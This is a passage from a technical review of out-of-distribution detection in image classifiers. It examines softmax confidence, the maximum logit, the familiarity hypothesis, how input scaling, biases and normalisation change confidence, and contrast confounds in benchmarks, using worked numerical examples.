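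To combine the two properties, Pearce and colleagues assume weight vectors of length 1, a cosine C for the predicted class and a cosine of −1/(K − 1) for every other class. Each gap between the top logit and another is then ‖h‖(C + 1/(K − 1)), and

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (C + 1/(K − 1))))

With three classes, a feature norm of 4 and C = 1, MSP is 0.995. Halving the norm lowers it to 0.909, and so does reducing C to 0.25. Pearce and colleagues describe their assumptions as strong, and strictly the assumptions are consistent with each other only when C = 1. Evenly spread vectors of equal length sum to zero, so the cosines must too, and the other cosines have to rise as C falls. The formula therefore overstates confidence for unusual combinations of features, but it correctly predicts that lowering either the norm or C reduces confidence.

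### The familiarity hypothesis

An image could get a low maximum logit because it lacks features of the known classes, or because it contains something that counts against those classes, as wheels might count against "dog". In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that the score drops mainly because familiar features are missing, and that new features have little effect on it.

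Their first evidence comes from a DenseNet, another convolutional network, trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes had about ten active features on average (features with an activation above 1), while images from the other four classes had only about six.

Dietterich and Guyer ran a more elaborate experiment to find which features were missing. They trained a classifier on eight PASCAL VOC classes, with matching ImageNet photographs added, and kept seven other classes as unfamiliar. They then blurred the object in each familiar test picture, left the background sharp, and recorded how the features changed. A feature whose activation falls when the object is blurred responds to something present in the object, and one whose activation rises responds to something being absent. Either kind can have a positive or a negative weight for a given class.

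For each unfamiliar picture, they calculated how much these groups of features lowered the maximum logit compared with an average familiar picture of the predicted class. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, features that respond to something present and have positive weight lowered it by 6.23. Features that respond to an absence and have negative weight lowered it by 1.11. A new object part could lower the logit through features that respond to something present and have negative weight, but these lowered it by only 0.13. Across all 857 unfamiliar pictures, almost all the variation in the maximum logit came from features that respond to something present and have positive weight.

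This is the best evidence for the hypothesis because it measures the rival explanation directly. The result is partly to be expected, though, because a network has no particular reason to develop a feature for an object part that never appears in its training data, so such a part may well be unable to affect the logits. Dietterich and Guyer themselves think that detecting familiarity may be an inherent consequence of learning from data without the new classes.

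They also tested three predictions:

- **Hidden objects should look unfamiliar.** Blurring the familiar objects reduced AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- **Training on additional classes should help, by producing more informative features.** With ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten as unfamiliar, adding the other 80 to the training data raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%. The score was still the largest logit among the original ten.
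- **The maximum logit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average and doesn't select the features relevant to each class. The AUROCs were 88.3% and 59.7% on CIFAR-10.

All three predictions held, but they are weaker evidence than the blurring analysis, because hiding the object would hurt nearly any detector that depends on content, and better features should help most detectors whatever the mechanism.

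If the hypothesis is right, a photograph of a familiar dog beside an unknown animal will usually pass as familiar, because the dog supplies all the features needed for a high logit. A weakly activated feature lowers the logit just as a partly missing one does, so the score alone can't distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar one whose features are weakly activated. Pearce and colleagues note that scaling up pixel values can scale up the features too.

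Cross-entropy leaves the overall level of the logits undetermined, but in Dietterich and Guyer's network, each feature's weights added up to almost zero across the classes. They attribute this to small starting weights and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Apart from the constants c_k, the average logit is then close to zero for every image, so the maximum logit and high-temperature MSP should rank images in nearly the same order.

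### How much the feature norm contributes

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommended the maximum logit because unfamiliar images tend to have smaller feature norms and the softmax removes much of that information. But most of the improvement it reported came from training better classifiers. Longer training, stronger data augmentation and other changes raised MSP's average AUROC on six small benchmarks from 79.0% to 92.8%, and switching to the maximum logit then raised it to 94.6%.

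Across these benchmarks, the correlation between a network's accuracy on the known classes and its AUROC was 0.95. On ImageNet, across different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unfamiliar classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. This fits the familiarity hypothesis if more accurate classifiers have more specific features, which objects from unfamiliar classes are less likely to activate.

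Vaze and colleagues offer a different explanation. They expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. But calibration is defined on familiar data, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar images. More accurate classifiers also aren't always better at detecting unfamiliar images, since the modern ResNet-50 training recipe described earlier raised accuracy but sharply lowered AUROC.

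Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the norm and the angle separately. They used a network trained on CIFAR-100, six unfamiliar datasets and three training losses. Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples, and center loss, which they add to cross-entropy, pulls the features of each class together. The figures are average AUROCs in per cent:

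| Training loss | MSP | Maximum logit | Largest cosine alone | Feature norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.2 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 56.9 |
| Focal | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 43.9 |
| Center | 74.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 64.9 |

The norm alone was only slightly better than chance with cross-entropy and worse than chance with focal loss. The cosine alone did at least as well as the maximum logit, to within a few hundredths of a point. With cross-entropy, it beat MSP by more than five points without using the norm, so the norm can't be the main reason that the maximum logit beat MSP here. Competition between similar classes, of which CIFAR-100 has many, seems a more likely reason.

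These results are consistent with the familiarity hypothesis, since a missing feature can change the angle as well as the norm. The crocodile image has a low cosine partly because crocodiles have no fur. Zhang and Xiang also found that unfamiliar images had a smaller norm on average throughout training, but this difference is not enough for good detection if the norms of individual familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily.

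The usefulness of the norm depends on how the network is trained. With an ordinary last layer, training can reduce the loss by lengthening the feature vectors of easy images, and Zhang and Xiang suggest that it neglects the hard ones as a result. Familiar images then have widely varying norms. When they trained with a cosine classifier, whose logits depend only on the angle, the norm's AUROC rose from 56.9% to 76.4%. Adding center loss raised it to 89.9%.

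Their own score, Decoupling MaxLogit, adds the cosine and the norm with an adjustable weight instead of multiplying them. On the ordinary cross-entropy network, it scored 82.3%, 1.4 points above the maximum logit. An extended version takes the cosine from one specially trained network and the norm from another, which requires twice as much training. It reached 91.6% on CIFAR-100 and 93.2% on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's maximum logit reached 86.6%. As in the work of Vaze and colleagues, changing the training helped much more than changing the formula.

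### The wrong-questions objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no formula of this kind can be fixed. In their main example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs is shown an airplane. They argue that the classifier may be confident if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, even though the airplane looks like neither.

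The first premise is that training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other, but not features that distinguish those classes from everything else. This is true of the loss function. In the dog and cat classifier above, fur adds the same amount to both logits, which cancels in the softmax, so fur doesn't help tell the two classes apart.

The second premise is that an unfamiliar object can have one of the separating features. Suppose the airplane's long, pointed nose strongly activates the muzzle feature and nothing else, giving (0, 10, 0). The airplane's logits are then 8 for dog and 0 for cat, so its MSP is 0.9997, higher than the familiar dog's 0.998. The maximum logit does slightly better because the airplane's 8 is below the dog's 10, but a threshold that accepts 95% of real dogs might easily be below 8.

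Pearce and colleagues prove that with two or three classes, evenly spread weights and a fixed norm, lowering the largest cosine always lowers the MSP. This doesn't rule out the airplane example, because two evenly spread weights would be opposites. Fur would then have no weight, and the airplane would have a larger cosine than the dog.

Li and colleagues produced such failures in real networks. They trained a LeNet-5 to distinguish cars from trucks and showed it dogs. Its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks. They also trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. Classifiers with two or three classes need few features, so the objection is more likely to hold for them. But even with networks trained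 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the logit-based scores did about as well as chance on pictures of striped textures.

The third premise is that if an unfamiliar image and a familiar one have the same features, no score calculated from those features can separate them. This is true by definition. To estimate how often it happens, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that a real detector wouldn't have. With ImageNet as the familiar images and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar ones, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect, even with the features of a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot.

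Pearce and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion by another method. In their ResNet-18 networks, they attributed 7.4 points of missing AUROC to overlapping features and only 4.2 to how the softmax handles those features. This also suggests that a better formula would not solve the problem.

The last premise is that uncertainty about an image's label differs from uncertainty about whether the image is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the familiar images, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%.

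They argue that the common remedies don't address any of this. Some methods, such as averaging several networks, are meant to measure uncertainty about the model itself. That uncertainty shrinks as the familiar data grow, but unfamiliar objects don't become rarer. Adding an "other" class works only if its examples resemble the unfamiliar images that appear later. When they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", it handled bottles and cans well but failed on hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about a large set of outliers improved detection of most new classes but somewhat reduced accuracy under covariate shift.

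Confidence-based scores do work on many benchmarks, and Li and colleagues accept that the results are sometimes reasonable. Their airplane example shows that a classifier can make a confident mistake. On the filtering account, such mistakes aren't typical because most objects do not strongly activate one separating feature and little else.

The benchmark results are less reassuring on FPR95 than on AUROC. For an ordinary ImageNet network, Zhang and Xiang report an average AUROC of 81.8% for MSP but an FPR95 of 68.8%. Li and colleagues found a similar FPR95 across 14 ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar datasets, averaging 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for the maximum logit. A detector like this is useful for deciding which images a person should check first, but it is a poor safeguard if the system has to stop most unfamiliar objects while accepting 95% of familiar ones.

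The claim that there is no simple fix seems too strong if it includes training on more varied data. Dietterich and Guyer gained 13 points of AUROC by adding 80 classes, and Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps. They compared 54 networks and found that MSP's AUROC generally rose with accuracy, but that the pretraining data mattered more among the most accurate networks. However, some of the best results need to be discounted. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K, so those networks may already have learned the supposedly unfamiliar classes.

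## What multiplying pixel values does to logits and confidence

A familiar object can get a low logit because its features are weak rather than missing. Multiplying every input value by the same factor a < 1 weakens all of these features. For a simplified network, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect on MSP and the maximum logit. Real networks deviate from this result because they contain additive constants and normalisation layers.

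### Networks without biases

A convolution or fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, and usually adds a learned constant, the bias. In what follows, x stands for the numbers that enter the network, and every bias is zero. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, go through such a network one layer at a time:

- A convolution computes weighted sums over small patches, and Σ w_i(ax_i) = a Σ w_i x_i. A fully connected layer does the same over all its inputs.
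- ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. For a > 0, max(0, at) = a max(0, t).
- Pooling keeps the largest value in a patch or takes the average, and either one becomes a times as large.
- A skip connection adds a block's input to its output. If the block G satisfies G(ax) = aG(x), then ax + G(ax) = a(x + G(x)).

Each layer passes the factor a on to the next. If two layers f₁ and f₂ both have the property, then f₂(f₁(ax)) = f₂(a f₁(x)) = a f₂(f₁(x)), and the same step extends it to any number of layers. For the whole network, up to and including the logits,

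f(ax) = a f(x) for every a > 0

This property is called positive homogeneity. It does not make the network linear, because f(x + y) can still differ from f(x) + f(y). Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove the property in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* for any activation function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero, including leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

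### The same class at a different temperature

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number keeps their order, so the predicted class stays the same. The maximum logit is multiplied by a. In the softmax, exp(z_k) becomes exp(az_k), which is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/a. Halving the input therefore changes MSP exactly as a temperature of 2 would. For an image with logits (2, 1, 0):

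| a | Logits | Maximum logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 4 | 0.87 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| towards 0 | towards (0, 0, 0) | towards 0 | towards 1/3 |

A maximum-logit threshold of 1.5 accepts the original image and flags the halved one, although the network predicts the same class for both. An MSP threshold of 0.6 does the same. More generally, a positive threshold λ flags an image with maximum logit M once the scaling factor a is less than λ/M, so slight dimming is enough to flag an image that barely passed.

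Scaling the input can raise MSP while lowering the maximum logit. Scaling by a multiplies every gap d_j between the top logit and another by a, so MSP becomes 1/(1 + Σ exp(−ad_j)), which rises with a unless all the logits are equal. The maximum logit rises with a only if it is positive. For example, if the logits are (−1, −2, −3), doubling the input raises MSP from 0.67 to 0.87 but lowers the maximum logit from −1 to −2.

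The maximum logit and MSP also behave differently on a benchmark where every familiar and unfamiliar image is multiplied by the same factor. The maximum logits all change in proportion, so their order and AUROC stay the same. The order of the images by MSP can change, as it can with any change of temperature. The ambiguous dog and the mop discussed earlier swapped places at a temperature of about 20, and multiplying both inputs by 0.05 would have the same effect in a homogeneous network.

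If only some images are dim, the maximum logit can reorder them too. A familiar image with a maximum logit of 2 ranks above an unfamiliar one with 1.4, but below it if dimming halves its logit to 1. In the dog and cat classifier used earlier, the familiar dog had features (6, 8, 0) and the slipper had (1.5, 2, 0). If the layers that produce the features are homogeneous, multiplying the dog image's pixel values by 1/4 gives it the slipper's features, because scaling changes the feature norm but none of the angles. Any score computed from those features is then the same for both images.

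### Biases

A single additive constant breaks the rule that scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Hesse and colleagues give the simplest example, F(x) = wx + b, where F(0) is b rather than zero. In a deep network, biases also act as thresholds inside the ReLUs. *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) points out that scaling the input may therefore change which ReLUs are active.

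To see what this does to a classifier, take an image with two pixels, 0.8 and 0.2, and a single hidden unit that detects the edge between them:

h = max(0, 10(x₁ − x₂) − 3)

Let the dog logit be h and the cat logit be a constant 1.

| a | Dog logit | Cat logit | Predicted class | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Dog | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 1 | Dog | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Cat | 0.73 |
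| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | Cat | 0.73 |

The predicted class changes, and MSP falls and then rises. Below a = 0.5, the edge is too weak to pass the threshold of 3, and the outputs no longer depend on the image. A detector with an MSP threshold of 0.6 would flag the image at a = 0.67 but accept it as a cat at a = 0.25. The maximum logit never falls below 1.

There is a general formula for this as long as the same ReLUs stay active and max pooling keeps selecting the same positions. Within that range, the network computes f(x) = Vx + q, where the matrix V collects the effect of the weights and the vector q collects the effect of the biases. Then

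f(ax) = aVx + q = a f(x) + (1 − a)q

Dimming moves the logits from f(x) towards q. In the example, while the hidden unit is active, q is (−3, 1), which favours cat. The constants matter more for a dim input than for a bright one, and their effect on the scores depends on what the network has learned.

When the multiplier a reaches zero, the logits depend only on the network's constant terms, such as biases. A network without biases then gives every class a logit of zero, so the MSP is 1/K. Geng and colleagues fed all-zero inputs to several well-known architectures with biases, including ResNets, EfficientNet and ViT. All of them favoured some classes over others, and ViT did so heavily. An ordinary network may therefore give a very dim image a fairly high MSP for a class unrelated to its content.

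Geng and colleagues also measured how the accuracy of ordinary networks changes when they multiply the test inputs by smaller and smaller factors. The MNIST network is fully connected and the others are convolutional. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset and network | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.1 | 87.1 | 79.5 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 89.1 | 67.1 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
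| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.6 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 66.7 | 47.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

At the smallest factor, the accuracies are about what a network would get by assigning every image to the same class, which fits the idea that only the constants remain. At moderate factors, the networks differ a great deal. A factor of 0.25 lowers accuracy by about 9 points for the ImageNet network and almost 48 for the CIFAR-100 network, so knowing that a network has biases isn't enough to predict how sensitive it will be. The versions without biases kept exactly the same accuracy at every factor.

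That exact match implies that the factor multiplied the numbers entering the network, after any mean had been subtracted. Hesse and colleagues describe one of their examples as a normalised image multiplied by 0.3. Such scaling fades a photograph towards the average colour of the training set rather than towards black. Their ordinary AlexNet, an early convolutional network, also lost a lot of accuracy as the factor fell.

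### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain batch normalisation, which adjusts each feature using a mean μ and a variance σ². During training, it computes these from the current batch of images. At test time, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) describes, it uses fixed values estimated from the training data. For a feature t, it then computes

BN(t) = γ(t − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With all of these fixed, the formula has the form At + B, where A = γ/√(σ² + ε) and B = β − Aμ. Multiplying t by a gives

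BN(at) = aAt + B = a BN(t) + (1 − a)B

so batch normalisation at test time breaks homogeneity unless B happens to be zero. With μ = 2, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, and leaving out ε, a feature of 4 becomes 2, but a feature of 2 becomes 0 and not 1. Removing the biases from the convolutions does not help if batch normalisation follows them, since B is itself a bias. *Batch Normalization* calls the test-time operation "simply a linear transform", which is true only in the loose sense that allows an added constant.

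In training mode, by contrast, multiplying an entire batch by a scales its mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the layer's output stays the same apart from the effect of ε. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) lists batch normalisation as invariant to rescaling the whole dataset but not to rescaling a single example. A detector usually receives dim images one at a time, with the training statistics already fixed, so the single-example case applies.

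Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each example from its own features. Multiplying those features by a multiplies both statistics by a, and the factor cancels:

(at − aμ)/(aσ) = (t − μ)/σ

When the input to layer normalisation is scaled down, the output stays the same apart from the effect of the small ε, whereas the output of a homogeneous function would shrink in proportion. If layer normalisation were a network's first operation, with nothing added beforehand, the logits, MSP and maximum logit would not depend on a.

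A standard vision transformer first converts each patch of the image into features with a linear layer, then adds a bias and a vector that encodes the patch's position. Dimming the image shrinks the pixels' contribution to this sum but leaves the bias and position vector unchanged. Layer normalisation removes the overall size of the sum, but it can't restore the proportion between the image and the position vector.

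Skip connections cause a further mismatch. A transformer block typically computes t + G(LN(t)), so halving t halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If t is 4 and the second term is 1, the output falls from 5 to 3, not to 2.5. Many transformers also use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is not homogeneous either. It maps 1 to about 0.84 and 0.5 to about 0.35, which is less than half of 0.84.

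Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, measured the effect of one such layer in a network that removes noise from photographs. The homogeneity condition is the same as for a classifier. He removed all the biases, replaced GELU with leaky ReLU, and used a batch normalisation that only divides by a fixed standard deviation. He then scaled the input and compared the new output with the original output scaled by the same factor, calculating the error as the size of the difference divided by the size of the scaled original output. The error was zero for factors that are powers of two, which computers multiply by exactly, and below 0.0001 for factors such as 0.3 and 3.7. A single layer normalisation raised the error to about 0.9.

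### Adding a constant to every pixel

An intensity offset needs its own treatment, because homogeneity says nothing about it. If every pixel rises by b, the output of a convolution without a bias becomes

Σ w_i(x_i + b) = Σ w_i x_i + b Σ w_i

The offset doesn't change the output of an edge detector whose weights sum to zero. It shifts the outputs of other filters in proportion to the sum of their weights, so the features change by different amounts, and the ReLUs may switch on or off.

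Even a network without any biases can change its prediction as a result. With two pixels again, let the dog logit be 10 max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the cat logit be 10x₂:

| Change | Pixels | Dog logit | Cat logit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |
| All values halved | 0.25, 0.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Offset of 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Offset of 0.3 | 0.8, 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |

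Halving the pixel values lowers the confidence but cannot change the predicted class. The offset of 0.3 makes the classifier predict "cat" with high confidence. No temperature turns the logits (3, 2) into (3, 5), so an offset, unlike intensity scaling, cannot be described as a change of temperature.

This matters even for plain darkening, because dataset standardisation subtracts the training mean, which acts as a bias before the first layer. A network can therefore satisfy f(au) = a f(u) exactly for the standardised input u and still change its prediction when the photograph gets darker. Changing the contrast of a normally exposed photograph is close to purely scaling u, so the result holds approximately in that case.

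Subtracting each image's own mean, by contrast, removes the offset but keeps the factor a. Tygert, Szlam and colleagues (2015) prepared their images this way in *Convolutional Networks and Learning Invariant to Homogeneous Multiplicative Scalings* and fed them to convolutional networks whose output scales by the same factor as their input.

It is possible to ask for a stricter property that covers offsets too:

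f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes an existing construction for this, again in networks that remove noise. The convolutions must have no biases and must map a constant input to the same constant, so the weights of a filter with one input channel must sum to 1. Ordinary ReLU is unsuitable because adding an offset before it can give a different result from adding it afterward. For example, max(0, −1 + 2) is 1, while max(0, −1) + 2 is 2. If a classifier had this property for each of its logits, adding an offset b to the pixel values would add b to every logit. MSP would stay the same, but the maximum logit would also change by b, so a fixed maximum-logit threshold would still be sensitive to the offset.

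Normalisation inside the network gives only partial protection. Layer normalisation cancels a constant added to every feature, but a pixel offset seldom adds the same constant to every feature, since that would require the filters' weights to have equal sums. RMSNorm, a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, doesn't cancel even a constant shift, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) notes.

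### Very large multipliers

Dimming an image increases the influence of the constant term q in f(x) = Vx + q relative to Vx, and brightening reduces it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove a general result about MSP for networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU, max or average pooling, a linear last layer, and biases. The result also covers batch normalisation at test time, which only multiplies by constants and adds them.

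Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region l it computes V_l x + q_l. The theorem assumes that no V_l has two identical rows, meaning that no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way within a region. Then for almost every input x, some class's softmax probability approaches 1 as a grows:

MSP(ax) → 1 as a → ∞

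"Almost every" excludes only a set of inputs with zero volume. The proof has three steps:

1. As a increases, ax moves along a straight line away from the origin. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of a the line stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, the logit of class k is a(v_k · x) + q_k, where v_k is row k of V. One class has the largest v_k · x. Two classes could tie only if (v_k − v_j) · x = 0, and since the rows differ, this holds only on a flat surface with zero volume.
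3. The gap between the winning class and any other class j is a(v_k − v_j) · x + q_k − q_j. The first term grows without limit and the second is fixed, so every exp(−gap) goes to zero and MSP goes to 1.

The condition on the rows is mild. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, and a violation would affect only inputs whose lines end up in that region. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature doesn't stop MSP from going to 1, because the gaps between logits still grow without limit. But the theorem doesn't carry over directly from MSP to the maximum logit. If the largest v_k · x is negative, the maximum logit goes to minus infinity even as MSP goes to 1, and a maximum-logit detector would flag the input.

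The theorem also doesn't cover a transformer with layer normalisation just before its last layer. With H features, the normalised vector has length √H before the learned gain and bias, whatever the input. The logits are therefore bounded, so MSP can't come arbitrarily close to 1, although the bound may well be high enough to make no practical difference.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on random noise. They searched for the smallest scaling factor that raised a network's confidence to 99.9%, and the median over 10,000 noise images was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They also trained networks to have low confidence on noise and on small alterations of it. With this training, the median factor rose to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, so scaling could still produce high confidence.

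### Bounded pixel values

Real images can't be arbitrarily bright, since their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. Pearce and colleagues make this limit a central objection, arguing that magnifying a training example is the most obvious way to create an outlier in a two-dimensional diagram but doesn't carry over to images. Software can easily check whether a pixel is out of range. They also ask whether MNIST digits with magnified pixel intensity should count as OOD.

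Hein and colleagues also clipped the multiplied noise back to the permitted range. The ordinary networks still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of the noise images a confidence above 95%. Valid images can therefore produce the overconfidence, but the experiment provides little evidence about photographs that are merely brighter, because clipping turns the noise into a different picture. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, every value above 0.12 becomes 1, so about 88% of the values are at the maximum and the rest form scattered dark specks.

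Pearce and colleagues are right that the limit a → ∞ is irrelevant to ordinary images. A photograph whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be multiplied by at most 1.25 before clipping starts. Darkening has no such limit, because multiplying a valid image by any factor between 0 and 1 gives another valid image. A range check would therefore never catch a photograph that is too dark.

A 7 remains a 7 at any intensity, so under a definition based on semantic shift a magnified 7 is still ID, and higher confidence in the right class is harmless. A dimmed 7 is also ID under this definition, but a homogeneous network's MSP falls towards 1/K as the input dims, so the detector can wrongly flag it. Moderate brightening can also do harm when the object is OOD. If the object has logits of (1, 0.5, 0), its MSP is 0.51 and a threshold of 0.6 flags it, but doubling the input raises the MSP to 0.67 and the detector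 accepts it.

### The VGG-16 example

In *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) ran VGG-16, a convolutional network, on one ImageNet picture at three intensities. The softmax confidence was 0.879 at 0.7 times the original intensity, 0.925 at the original intensity, and 0.969 at 1.3 times.

They explain this by saying that convolutions, fully connected layers, max pooling, batch normalisation and the common activation functions all preserve scaling, so the whole network does too. This is wrong for batch normalisation at test time unless B is zero, and it holds for the other layers only if they have no biases. The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, but it does have biases.

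Their figures show that the network wasn't homogeneous with respect to the factor they applied. Let r_j = exp(−d_j) be the probability of rival class j divided by that of the winner. The sum of the r_j is 1/MSP − 1, which at the original intensity is 1/0.9249 − 1, or 0.081. In a homogeneous network, a factor of 0.7 would turn each r_j into r_j^0.7. The sum of these powers is at least as large as the power of the sum, 0.081^0.7, or 0.172. MSP could therefore be at most 1/1.172, or 0.853, but the reported value is 0.879. For a factor of 1.3, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.963, which the reported 0.969 satisfies. Biases could explain the discrepancy at 0.7, and so could subtracting a mean colour after the multiplication.

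Subramanya and colleagues also prove that multiplying a vector of logits by k > 1 raises the largest softmax probability, which is correct unless all the logits are equal. They then claim that an input with a larger norm always gets higher confidence, regardless of the data. The proof compares a vector of logits with a multiple of itself, so it can't support a claim about two different images. In the network without biases from the section on offsets, the pixels (0.5, 0.2) have a norm of 0.54 and an MSP of 0.73, while (0.6, 0.3) have a larger norm, 0.67, and an MSP of 0.50. With biases, the claim can fail even for two intensities of the same picture, as it did for the edge detector, whose MSP was 0.73 at a = 0.5 and 0.50 at a = 0.67.

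The example shows that an ordinary trained network's confidence can rise with image intensity while the content stays the same. But it is only one picture, and the paper's systematic experiments tested noise, blur, JPEG compression and adversarial changes, not brightness.

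## Whether detectors respond to content or to pixel statistics

If a benchmark's unfamiliar images are darker or flatter than its familiar ones, any score that rises with intensity will partly separate the two sets, even if it carries no information about what the images show. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a detector responds to content, unless this explanation can be ruled out.

### How much contrast alone can contribute

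Take the standard deviation of an image's pixel values as its contrast. Suppose that contrast is normally distributed with a spread of 0.05 in both sets, around an average of 0.25 for familiar images and 0.20 for unfamiliar ones. A detector uses contrast itself as its familiarity score. Its AUROC is the probability that a random familiar image has more contrast than a random unfamiliar one. The difference between the two contrasts is also normal, with a mean of 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 and a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.0707, so

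AUROC = Φ(0.05/0.0707) = Φ(0.707) = 76%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This detector would give a photograph the same score after somebody shuffled all its pixels. To accept 95% of familiar images, it needs a threshold of 0.168, which 74% of the unfamiliar images exceed. An AUROC of 76% and an FPR95 of 74% are only a little worse than the 81.8% and 68.8% that Zhang and Xiang reported for MSP on ImageNet. The similarity doesn't mean that MSP measures contrast, but figures of that size can't rule it out.

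If the unfamiliar images have more contrast than the familiar ones, averaging 0.30, the same formula gives Φ(−0.707), or 24%. The detector is then worse than chance, because it usually ranks an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one.

Real scores probably depend on both content and other things. Suppose a score is the sum of contrast and an independent content term, which also has a spread of 0.05 and averages 0.05 higher for familiar images. The content term alone has an AUROC of 76%.

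| Average contrast of unfamiliar images | Contrast alone | Content alone | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 76% | 76% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 76% | 69% |
| 0.30 | 24% | 76% | 50% |

The detector and its ability to recognise content are the same in all three rows. Its AUROC falls from 84% to 50% only because the unfamiliar dataset changes. The AUROC in the middle row is below the 76% that content alone gives, because differences in contrast between individual images add noise even when the two sets have the same average contrast.

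### When both sets come from the same source

One way to reduce the confound is to draw both sets from the same source. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) introduced a dataset of the same name for this purpose, and several of the comparisons above used it. Its 31,807 images in 637 classes come from ImageNet-21K, the extended version of ImageNet, so the familiar and unfamiliar images were collected by the same procedure.

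The researchers spent most of their effort making sure that the unfamiliar classes did not overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones. They removed every class that contains or belongs to a familiar class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed all organisms, because ImageNet's categories for living things overlap inconsistently. They then spent 26 hours checking the rest by eye and removed classes like "aqualung", because nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, a familiar class.

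They then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. For comparison, they used OpenImage-O, a hand-selected set of unfamiliar images from outside the ImageNet family. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent. In the last column, the unfamiliar images come from ImageNet-OOD and the familiar ones from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes.

| Score | ImageNet and OpenImage-O | ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD |
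|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| Largest cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

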